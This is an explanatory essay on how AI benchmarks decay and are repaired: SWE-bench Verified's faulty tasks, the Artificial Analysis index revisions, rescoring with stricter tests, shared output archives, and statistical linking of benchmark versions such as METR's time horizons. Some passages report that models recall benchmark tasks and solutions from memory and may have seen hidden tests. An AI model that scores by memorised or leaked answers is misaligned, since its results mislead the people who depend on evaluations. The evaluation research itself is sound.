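OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Each task describes a fault in one of twelve open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that a hidden set of tests passes. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI looked into why progress had slowed.

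OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description left open. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. In one of these, the original code change had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

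The 59% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, though some reports of the audit could give the impression that it covers the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Models could still pass some of these tasks by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not name, and in its written reasoning the model recalled from the project's release notes when that parameter had appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the original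 fix when given only the task's identifier.

This is extremal Goodhart, much like the earlier example of an answer key with mistakes. OpenAI competes on the benchmark and chose which tasks to audit, but the tasks are public, so anyone can check its examples.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If all of those were impossible, no honest score could exceed about 70%. But some of the tests let incomplete fixes pass, so a score of 80.3% does not prove memorisation, and it is hard to say what it does measure. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know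 much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

Epoch AI still reports results on SWE-bench Verified, under the label "Flawed". Its *SWE-bench Verified* page also documents a break in the record in February 2026, when the group upgraded the tools and token limits it gives to models. Scores rose significantly, although the tasks and the metric stayed the same. Epoch AI reran the key models, and its default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

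### The Artificial Analysis index from version 4 to version 5

An index that averages several benchmarks can remain useful after one of them saturates, because its organisers can replace that benchmark. Artificial Analysis did this repeatedly in 2026 with its Intelligence Index. It released version 4 in January, and on 4 September it announced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The update also doubled the weight of private tests from 20% to 40% to make the index harder to game.

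Version 5 followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three more tests, which covered office work, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. It gave no reasons in the announcement. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions, with a refined selection called HLE-Diamond. It also left out the 30 of CritPt's 70 physics problems that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Private tests, or tests with held-out answers, now make up 60% of the index.

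The table lists the five tests for which Artificial Analysis gave both the top score and the best open-weight model's score. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download it. The tests' weights and the private column come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

| Test | Weight | Private | Best score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | yes | 46% | 28% |
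| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | no | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | yes | 72% | 45% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | no | 68% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | no | 67% | 67% |

In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the whole index. In version 5, the gap was twelve points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best model that people could download scored 32, or 26 points behind the leader.

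Open models' deficit grew by nine points from one version to the next partly because the scale was stretched. When organisers remove questions that all the leading models answer correctly, each remaining question counts for more. Between two models that both solve the 30 easy CritPt problems, a lead of seven problems is worth 10 percentage points on the full set of 70 but 17.5 on the remaining 40. The same stretching appears in the gap between a model's lowest and highest effort settings, which grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, a three-point gap would have grown to between four and six points.

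The remainder could mean that open-weight models had been fitted to the old public tests and that the private tests revealed this. The breakdown supports this only weakly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 37% and 34% for Kimi. At their weights in the index, these two tests account for about seven of the twelve points, and neither is private. But Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so fitting to older tests could still be part of the explanation.

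An open-weight model led only one test in the table, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs of knowledge of that benchmark's hidden tests in the work of the leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lead may therefore overstate its ability, in which case the true gap is wider.

The new tests leave more room for scores to rise, but several are small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a score of 63% has a standard error of nearly six points, and the order of the top three models (63%, 59% and 58%) is uncertain. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index at the same time to track models over the years, so the main index is no longer needed for that purpose.

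### Who decides, and when

Artificial Analysis said in September that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep its index stable while companies launched major models. Waiting treats those launches equally, but the organisers keep publishing a ranking they already plan to replace. Which model leads can then depend on when they update the index. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 61 points and ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, under version 4.2, Astra ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

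Version 4.2 also arrived while people in South Korea were already arguing about the index's value. Motif Technologies had the highest index score among contestants in a government programme to develop national AI models, but the government eliminated it after experts and users rated its model lower. Critics took this as evidence that the index was a poor guide to real performance. In an interview with Jang Yu-mi (2026) of ZDNet Korea, George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, denied that the update was a response to the Motif case. He said that the firm had been increasing the share of private tests all along and applied the same method to every model. According to the September announcement, work on version 5 had been under way for months, which fits his account, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

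SPEC and CASP largely avoid this kind of suspicion because they announce their timetables. Processor makers knew in May 2026 that the old suite would close in November, regardless of the results by then. Akhtar and colleagues similarly recommend that designers write down at the start when they will revise or retire a benchmark. A nine-year cycle like SPEC's would be far too slow for language models, but organisers could fix a rule in advance instead of a date. For example, they could drop a test from the index once the top five models are statistically tied.

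### Private tests

Keeping questions secret makes it much harder for a model to memorise them, and developers can't tune a system to questions they never see. But an evaluator who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them. Developers can also train on tasks of the same kind, and secrecy doesn't prevent metric exploitation.

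Private test problems may also be visible to a company whose models are being tested. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, this became known only in December 2024, on the day the company announced a record score of 25.2%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but a reader comparing its score with a rival's has to trust that it didn't. The holdout helps only if Epoch AI reports results on it separately.

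Secrecy also hides mistakes from people who might report them. FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for 15% of the version 5 index and belongs to Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. It entered the index on the day it launched. Its tasks may be excellent, but other researchers could not examine them beforehand and still can't.

It is unclear how much outside checking would help. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified, where everything was public, lasted about 18 months before OpenAI's audit, and those in FrontierMath lasted about 19. In both cases the organisation that had built the benchmark did the audit that led to action. Public data does let outsiders check the findings afterwards. Anyone can open the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified and see that its tests require a function name the description never gives, whereas outsiders have to trust Epoch AI's figure of 42% for FrontierMath.

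Publishing a sample of the questions is a compromise between releasing them all and keeping them all private. With version 5, Artificial Analysis released a new public subset of its Omniscience questions, adjusted so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. Even a small sample can be informative if its items are typical of the rest. If FrontierMath's twelve public problems had contained errors at the same rate as the others, about five would have been faulty.

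## Rescoring old systems with new metrics

When organisers replace only a benchmark's metric, they can run the new one on each system's saved outputs and publish a complete new ranking, as KITTI did when it switched to HOTA. If they replace the questions, they need new answers from every system, and nobody may be able to run the older ones any more. Rescoring is the most direct way to change a metric and keep older systems in the ranking, but it only works if someone kept the outputs and enough information to interpret them.

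### Two leaderboards with corrected scoring

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that were too strict, but others are too lenient and accept faulty patches (code changes). In one task, the web framework Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail with a password stored as a number.

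In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write more demanding tests. Some of these run lines of code that the original tests missed. To find subtler gaps, a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All had passed the original tests, but 2,184, about a fifth, failed the new ones. The table gives the results for the top four agents, converted from percentages of the 500 tasks.

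| Agent | Passed original tests | Failed new tests | Still correct | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 394 | 83 | 311 | 1st → 5th |
| live-SWE-agent | 387 | 60 | 327 | 2nd → 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 78 | 306 | 3rd → 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run | 384 | 65 | 319 | 4th → 3rd |

TRAE had led live-SWE-agent by seven tasks but lost 23 more, so it ended up 16 behind.

The size of the drop depends on who writes the new tests. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found insufficient tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks. Under its tests, TRAE loses one percentage point and stays first. The stricter tests could also be wrong in places. The models that wrote them had seen the official fix, so the tests might reject correct solutions that differ from it. Yu and colleagues loosened any test that rejected a patch if at least two of three language models judged the patch equivalent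 to the fix, but those judgments can be wrong too. They also rescored only patches that had already passed, so an agent could not gain credit for correct patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected.

Hugging Face rescored the models on its Open LLM Leaderboard because the original script had marked some correct mathematics answers wrong. The leaderboard included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and the script searched for each answer after a fixed phrase. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the script missed correct answers that followed other wording, and did not recognise 0.333333 as 1/3. Hugging Face replaced it with a better answer checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average. DeepSeek's models, which usually put the final answer in a box, almost tripled their scores. The top four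 places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

The old score partly measured whether a model copied the format of the five worked examples in the prompt, which ended with the required phrase. Hugging Face decided that a mathematics test should not measure this, but it might still be useful to a developer whose software reads a model's answers automatically.

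### What to keep

A new metric may need information that the old one ignored, so organisers should keep more than the current scoring script uses.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every output, exactly as the system produced it | A new metric may use details that an old script removed |
| The inputs, reference answers and an ID for each item | Someone has to match outputs to questions |
| The version of the data | Different copies can give different scores |
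| The metric's code and settings | Others can check that the old scores reproduce |
| The protocol, including cost and running time | Scores from different conditions may not be comparable |
| Human ratings of the outputs | These show whether the new metric is better |

Data versions matter even for simple datasets. Iris, a table of flower measurements, has been used to test classification methods for decades. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers discovered, after years of use, that several public copies had different measurements for a few flowers. Accuracies from many published papers may therefore not be comparable.

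Evaluation software can cause much larger differences. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, which differed because of the programs that ran the test.

Sometimes a few stored totals are enough. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs calculate it per token and others per word:

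$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}}, \qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

Both formulas use the same $L$, the model's total prediction error on the text. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on one standard text. A reader who saw both figures called "perplexity" might think that one model was much better than another. Anyone who has $L$ and the token and word counts can calculate either figure without running the model again.

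Rescoring agents requires additional records, such as cost. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that let GPT-5.4 act as an agent, Codex and OpenClaw, on CocoaBench, a test for agents. Both reached the same accuracy, but Codex cost less and was faster on average. A later metric that includes cost can distinguish them only because someone recorded it.

Before running a new metric, organisers can rerun the old one on the stored outputs and compare the results with the published scores. If the scores differ, a missing file or a changed setting may explain some of the new metric's apparent effect.

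### Bidimensional leaderboards

Stored outputs don't help much if researchers keep using the old metric. In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) examined papers with "machine translation" in their titles from two 2021 conferences. Of these, 68% evaluated only with BLEU, and only 5% used recent metrics such as COMET. Among summarisation papers, 66% used only ROUGE. They think this is mainly because researchers value evaluation that is consistent and accessible over long periods. They propose having the leaderboard run the metrics, which keeps evaluation consistent and accessible.

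On a bidimensional leaderboard, developers of translation systems submit their systems' output, and developers of metrics submit a program.

1. It runs every metric on every system's output.
2. It calculates the correlation between each metric's scores and expert ratings of the same texts, and ranks the metrics by this correlation.
3. It ranks all the systems by the metric that came first.

When someone submits a better metric, the site reranks every system, including those whose developers have moved on to other work.

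The site also builds a combined metric, which competes with the single ones for first place. Let $h_k$ be the expert rating of text $k$, and $s_{jk}$ the score that metric $j$ gives it. The site looks for weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \Big(h_k - \sum_j w_j\, s_{jk}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part is the error in predicting the experts' ratings. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Kasai and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ until three metrics remained, so that other researchers could compute the combination without running a dozen programs. They tested the combination by leaving out one system's ratings at a time, fitting the weights on the others, and predicting the ratings they had left out.

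| Task | Best single metric | Its correlation with experts | Combination of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | COMET | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| English to German | COMET | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| News summaries | COMET | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Image captions | RefCLIP-S | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The combination helped clearly in only one case. For Chinese-to-English translation, it consisted of COMET, BLEURT and COMET-QE, which does not use a reference translation. COMET-QE with either of the other two metrics reached the same correlation as all three, 0.61, while COMET and BLEURT alone reached 0.57. On news summaries, one unusual system distorted the weights. Without that system, the combination beat COMET.

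The combination changes whenever someone submits a metric, so each version has a signature, similar to sacreBLEU's, that identifies the metrics it includes and their weights. Anyone can also download the outputs of all past systems.

### Machine text and human text

Kasai and colleagues also tested whether metrics treat human writing fairly. For each metric they fitted the equation

$$s_{ik} = \beta_0 \cdot \text{machine}_i + \beta_1 h_{ik} + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

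Here $s_{ik}$ is the metric's score for writer $i$ on item $k$, and $\text{machine}_i$ is 1 for a machine and 0 for a person. The term $\gamma_k$ accounts for items on which every score is high or low, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is noise. The equation holds the expert rating $h_{ik}$ constant, so $\beta_0$ measures how much higher the metric scores a machine's text than a human text that experts rate equally. $\beta_0$ is in standard deviations of the metric's scores.

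Most metrics overrated machine translations. For Chinese to English, $\beta_0$ was 0.62 for BLEU, 0.27 for COMET and 0.13 for COMET-QE. This is probably because people vary their wording more than machines do, so a good human translation may have little in common with the reference. COMET-QE avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reference, and for English to German it slightly favoured human translations.

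The size of the bias is uncertain. Each Chinese text had two human translations, one used as the reference and the other as the human entry. When Kasai and colleagues swapped them, BLEU's figure fell from 0.62 to 0.30 and COMET's from 0.27 to 0.08, but the direction of the bias stayed the same. If the bias holds generally, a developer whose system starts to write more like a person could lose points for it.

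These results depend on the human ratings. Kasai and colleagues used experts because crowdworkers made too many mistakes. For example, one Chinese sentence described the ability to seize opportunities, using a word that can also mean "camera". A machine translated it as "the current situation of the camera", and crowdworkers scored this higher than correct human translations.

Kasai and colleagues ranked metrics by how well they agreed with experts on individual texts, partly because there were too few systems for a reliable system-level comparison. But the leaderboard uses the top-ranked metric to rank whole systems. In the 2025 WMT data, the best metric for individual texts was not the best for whole systems, so this procedure could pick the wrong one. The site also shows system-level correlations.

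### GEM and Dynaboard

Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues introduced GEM in *The GEM Benchmark* (2021) as a "living benchmark" for systems that generate text, such as summaries or descriptions of tables. They planned to add new metrics as researchers developed them, replace tasks that systems had mastered, and release all outputs under an open licence. Unlike Kasai and colleagues, they preferred to report many measurements rather than let one metric decide a ranking, because they thought that competing for a top score hid systems' weaknesses.

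According to *GEMv2* (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), the first version of GEM was hard to expand because adding datasets was too complicated and running all the metrics in one program caused conflicts between the software packages they needed. In the second version, a metric can run in its own isolated environment. Every test item has a permanent ID, so the scoring program can put shuffled outputs back in order, and every online submission joins a public collection. GEM grew from 13 tasks to 40, and from 18 languages to 51.

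*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform, built by Facebook AI and Stanford, that kept the systems themselves rather than only their answers. Developers uploaded their models, and the platform ran them all on the same virtual hardware. The organisers could therefore test old models on new questions as well as with new metrics. They could also measure speed and memory use, which can't be worked out from saved answers.

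Dynaboard combined accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness into one score, and let users choose the weights. Before adding the measurements, it converted them all into points of accuracy:

$$\text{Dynascore} = \sum_M w_M \cdot \frac{M}{\text{rate}_M}$$

The user chooses the weight $w_M$, and $\text{rate}_M$ is the amount of measurement $M$ that counts as much as one point of accuracy. If saving half a gigabyte of memory counts as much as one point, a model that saves four gigabytes gets eight points before weighting.

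Changing the weights can change the ranking a lot. By default, accuracy counts for half of the score, and the large model T5 came third of seven on sentiment analysis, with 73% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues shifted some of the weight to speed and memory, FastText, a much smaller and older model with 53% accuracy, rose from last place to third.

Reweighting helps people choose a model, but it makes Dynascores hard to cite. The scores also depend on which models are on the leaderboard, because those models determine the exchange rate between memory and accuracy. The program sorts the models by accuracy, divides the gap in memory between each neighbouring pair by the gap in accuracy, and averages the results. Suppose X has an accuracy of 80% and saves 8 gigabytes, while Y has 76% and saves 12. The rate is 4/4, or one gigabyte per percentage point, and with equal weights both models score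 44. Adding a third model can change the rate, and with it the scores of X and Y.

| Model added | New exchange rate (GB per point) | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Z with 66% accuracy, saves 13 GB | 0.55 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Z with 75% accuracy, saves 8 GB | 2.50 | 41.6 | 40.4 |

Z is less accurate than both and may never interest anyone, but its presence determines which of them leads. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models are added, and they advise anyone who reports a Dynascore to include the weights, the model's rank and the other models' scores.

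None of the three projects became the usual way to report results. GEM had a second version within about a year, but Batzner and colleagues list neither it nor the other two among the 27 source organisations for their 2026 archive of test results. Translation researchers were still reporting BLEU in 2026.

### Shared archives of outputs

More recent projects collect existing results instead of asking researchers to submit to a new leaderboard. Batzner and colleagues' archive, Every Eval Ever, takes results from leaderboards, papers and testing programs and converts them to one file format. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Each record includes the model, the data, the metric and whether a higher score is better. A second, optional file holds the individual prompts and outputs.

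The archive accepts incomplete records, which helps explain its size but also makes most of it useless for rescoring. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and scores copied from a paper's tables usually come without the model's answers. The service that ran the model is unknown in 98% of the records. Averaged equally across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

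Other projects focus on individual test items. Batzner and colleagues are working with two of these projects, one of which gathers outputs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. A Stanford database also publishes item-level responses. Its entry for AIMS's *MathArena*, a set of competition mathematics problems, covers 1,734 items and 104 systems. If an archive records only which items each system got right, researchers can drop faulty items or change how much each item counts, but they can't apply a metric that depends on the text of the answers.

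Rerunning old models is an unreliable substitute for keeping their original outputs. Batzner and colleagues reran three openly available models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford testing project, and compared each answer's score with the official one. On a benchmark of facts, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the answers could explain the rest. On a reasoning benchmark, the official files contained empty answers from a model called Pythia, which had therefore scored zero, but the rerun produced actual answers. On a third benchmark, the two runs had no test items in common because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same selection procedure picked different examples.

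Keeping outputs also saves money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their archive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agents or repeated attempts.

### Where rescoring breaks down

Rescoring can include only systems whose outputs survive. *UTBoost* could not rescore coding agents whose developers had not published their patches. If TRAE, the leader, had been one of them, the organisers would have had no new score for it. They could have removed it or left its old score beside stricter ones, and either choice would mislead readers. Developers who expect to do badly under a new metric also have a reason to withhold their outputs, unless the leaderboard requires publication. If a developer has withdrawn a commercial model, nobody outside the company can rerun it to produce the missing outputs.

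Agents cause a different problem, because their saved output may not include the result. A code patch can be rescored, since anyone can apply it to a saved copy of the project and run more tests. But suppose an agent books a flight on a live website, and a new metric measures whether it found the cheapest one. The log shows which pages the agent opened, but perhaps not the fares on the pages it skipped, and the next day those fares are gone. Every Eval Ever can store an agent's messages, tool calls and logs. These would be enough to show whether the agent broke a new safety rule, but often not enough to show whether it could have done better.

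Rescoring can be unfair even when the outputs are complete, because systems respond to the rules they are given. If Jackson and colleagues had applied the Omniscience penalty for wrong answers to outputs from an older test that rewarded guessing, they would have penalised models for following the earlier rules. Rescoring is safest when the new metric corrects an error in measuring the same goal, as Hugging Face's answer checker did for mathematics. When the goal changes, researchers need to run the old systems again with new instructions.

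The human ratings used to justify a metric also become outdated. On the translation leaderboards of Kasai and colleagues, experts had rated ten sets of translations for each language pair, some of them human, while the leaderboards listed 19 and 17 systems. For summaries, they had rated 18 of 26. The site scores new, unrated systems with whichever metric best matched the experts' ratings of older ones. In January 2022 that was, for each language pair, a combination of three metrics that included COMET. By 2025 some developers had apparently tuned their systems to COMET, and its 2022 version matched human ratings less well than BLEU did. A leaderboard that still relied on the 2020 ratings would have continued to rank those systems partly by the metric they were tuned to. Organisers therefore need to pay for new ratings regularly, which reduces the savings from automatic scoring.

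Finally, rescoring changes results that people have already cited. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a user called Weyaxi asked in *About GSM8K Scores* why some models' scores were suddenly rising. The maintainers replied that they had found a bug affecting about 150 models, were rerunning them, and would make an announcement when they finished. Meanwhile, the table mixed corrected and uncorrected scores. It would have been better to prepare the new table separately, publish it all at once under a new version number, and keep the old one available, as KITTI did. Every Eval Ever never edits an accepted record. Its maintainers publish corrections and retractions separately, and keep both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, with the details that explain the difference.

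## Linking two versions of a benchmark through shared systems

When organisers replace a benchmark's questions and nobody can run the old systems any more, those systems can't be rescored. Organisers can still estimate how they would have scored on the new questions if some other systems have been scored on both versions. These systems serve as anchors, and their pairs of scores show how to convert the old scale to the new one. Exam boards have long had the same problem with successive editions of a test. The SAT, an American university admissions test, began linking its editions through an anchor in 1941, according to Moses's *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2025).

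### Interchangeable scores and weaker links

Test specialists reserve the word "equating" for the strongest kind of link, after which a score from one version can replace a score from the other for any purpose. Moses gives six requirements:

1. Both versions measure the same thing.
2. People take them under the same conditions.
3. Both are highly reliable, and equally so.
4. No test-taker, strong or weak, has a reason to prefer one version.
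5. The translation comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.
6. Translating a score and then translating it back gives the original score.

No real test meets all of these conditions perfectly, but two editions of an exam written to the same specification can come close. A new version of a benchmark usually doesn't come close, because organisers often want it to be harder or to test something more. For example, if the old version is saturated, the developer of the best system will prefer the new one, where the system's lead is visible.

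When two tests can't be equated, the link between them may differ from one group of test-takers to another, as Dorans and Holland showed in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000). This could easily happen with AI systems. For example, if open-weight models had been fitted to the older tests in the Artificial Analysis index, a link estimated only from closed models would overestimate the open-weight models' scores on the new version.

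The last requirement rules out ordinary regression. Linear equating matches the averages and standard deviations of the two versions:

$$\text{new} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(\text{old} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Regression multiplies the second term by the correlation between the versions. Suppose old scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, new scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation is 0.8. Equating turns an old score of 80 into a new score of 70, and 70 back into 80. Regression turns an old score of 80 into a new score of 64, and 64 back into about 73. Regression gives the better guess at one missing score because it allows for luck in the old one. But mixing regressed scores with real ones in a table would pull only the regressed systems towards the average.

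### Shared systems and shared questions

The most direct way to link two versions is to have one group take both. This is difficult with people because they get tired and learn from the first test. A language model with fixed weights does neither, so the design suits benchmarks well. Examiners can also assign people to versions at random, but this requires large samples, and a leaderboard may have only a few dozen systems.

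Another design has two groups of systems take different versions of the benchmark, along with a set of shared questions. Suppose old systems averaged 70% on the old version and 50% on the shared questions, while newer systems average 70% on the new version and 65% on the shared questions. The newer systems appear to be better, so the new version is probably harder. This works even for systems that nobody can run, if someone kept their results on each question. The 203 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged in FrontierMath could serve as shared questions. The method assumes that the shared questions are representative of both versions and relate to the rest of each test in the same way for both groups.

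When two versions of an exam share no test-takers or questions, examiners sometimes link them using other information about the test-takers, such as school grades. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) shows that this can bias the result if the two groups' background scores come from different tests. For language models, the obvious background information is a score on another benchmark, but developers often measure those scores under different protocols.

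### METR's two versions of the time horizon

The research group METR measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) announced a new version of the test. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228, and it ran on different software.

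METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR's comparison table gives both scores for seven models.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
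| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

A simple link between two versions has the form

$$g(\text{new}) = a + b\cdot g(\text{old}) + \text{error}$$

where $g$ converts scores to a chosen scale. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so the natural choice is the logarithm to base 2, on which each doubling counts as one step. If $b = 1$, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, $2^a$, and a doubling on the old version is still a doubling on the new one. If $b$ is greater than 1, the new version stretches the differences between models.

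Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted this equation to seven systems and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's horizon is four doublings longer than another's on the old version, a factor of 16, then the gap on the new version is $4 \times 1.206 \approx 4.8$ doublings, a factor of about 28. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be about 17 or 47.

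The stretch also makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Some people base forecasts on such figures. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and treats this as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away.

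METR also calculated a trend from 2019 onwards, using old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new scores for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This calculation assumes that the three oldest models would score the same on both versions. If they instead followed the line through the seven pairs in the table, a one-minute horizon on version 1.0 would become about 20 seconds on the new version, and the long-run trend would be steeper. But no model in the table had a horizon below five minutes on version 1.0, so the pairs give little evidence about models that weak.

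### How firm the METR slope is

A least-squares line through the January figures has a slope of 1.26, slightly steeper than Costa's. A later correction may explain the difference. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a mistake in the statistical model had made the horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short. METR's correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A change in the analysis can therefore alter a link even if the tasks and the models' answers stay the same.

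Costa checked the result by leaving out one system at a time, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This check can miss a problem that two similar systems share. In the January figures, leaving out both versions of GPT-4 lowers the slope to 1.03. The scores of the other five models then seem simply to have shifted up by about a fifth, although five models over such a narrow range are not enough to establish this.

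The fall among weaker models is probably real, because GPT-4o, which is not in the table, also dropped, from about nine minutes to five. But all three models belong to one company's model family. The new version may stretch the scale for every model, or it may contain tasks or software that suit this family badly. Results from a weak model by another developer would help distinguish these explanations.

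Costa used ordinary regression, which treats the old scores as exact, but they were far from exact. The old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Such errors usually make a fitted slope too shallow, so the true stretch could be larger. However, the two versions share many tasks, so a model that scored too high by chance on one probably did so on the other, and the direction of the bias is uncertain. Costa acknowledges that a method allowing for errors in both scores would be better. The audit also has a single author and uses only public records, so it needs repeating with more systems.

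### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions, different answer options and more demanding reasoning. In this comparison, the slope depends mostly on the choice of $g$. Two invented systems illustrate why, scoring 80% and 90% on MMLU and 64% and 80% on MMLU-Pro.

| Scale | Slope for the invented pair | Slope for Costa's six systems |
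|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 1.00 | 0.976 |
| Normal quantile (probit) | 1.10 | 1.043 |
| Raw percentage | 1.60 | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.89 | 1.984 |

On the log-odds scale, the new test is harder by the same amount for both systems. On the old test, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 for the weaker system and 9 to 1 for the stronger, a ratio of 2.25. On the new test they are 16 to 9 and 4 to 1, which is also a ratio of 2.25. The new test appears to spread the systems further apart only in raw percentages, where the gap grows from 10 points to 16.

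Log-odds and probit scales suit percentages because they allow for the ceiling at 100%, but Costa notes that this does not make either one the only correct choice. An analyst who reports a slope therefore has to say which scale it is on. MMLU-Pro tests somewhat different abilities from MMLU, so even a slope of exactly 1 would not make the two scores interchangeable.

### How many shared systems a link needs

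The uncertainty in the slope is approximately

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{d\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of shared systems, $s$ is their scatter around the line and $d$ is the standard deviation of their old scores on the chosen scale. Costa calculated how far the true slope would have to be from 1 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With seven systems, this takes a departure of about 3.5 standard errors. The standard error in the METR comparison is about 0.072, so the smallest departure it could reliably detect is 0.25.

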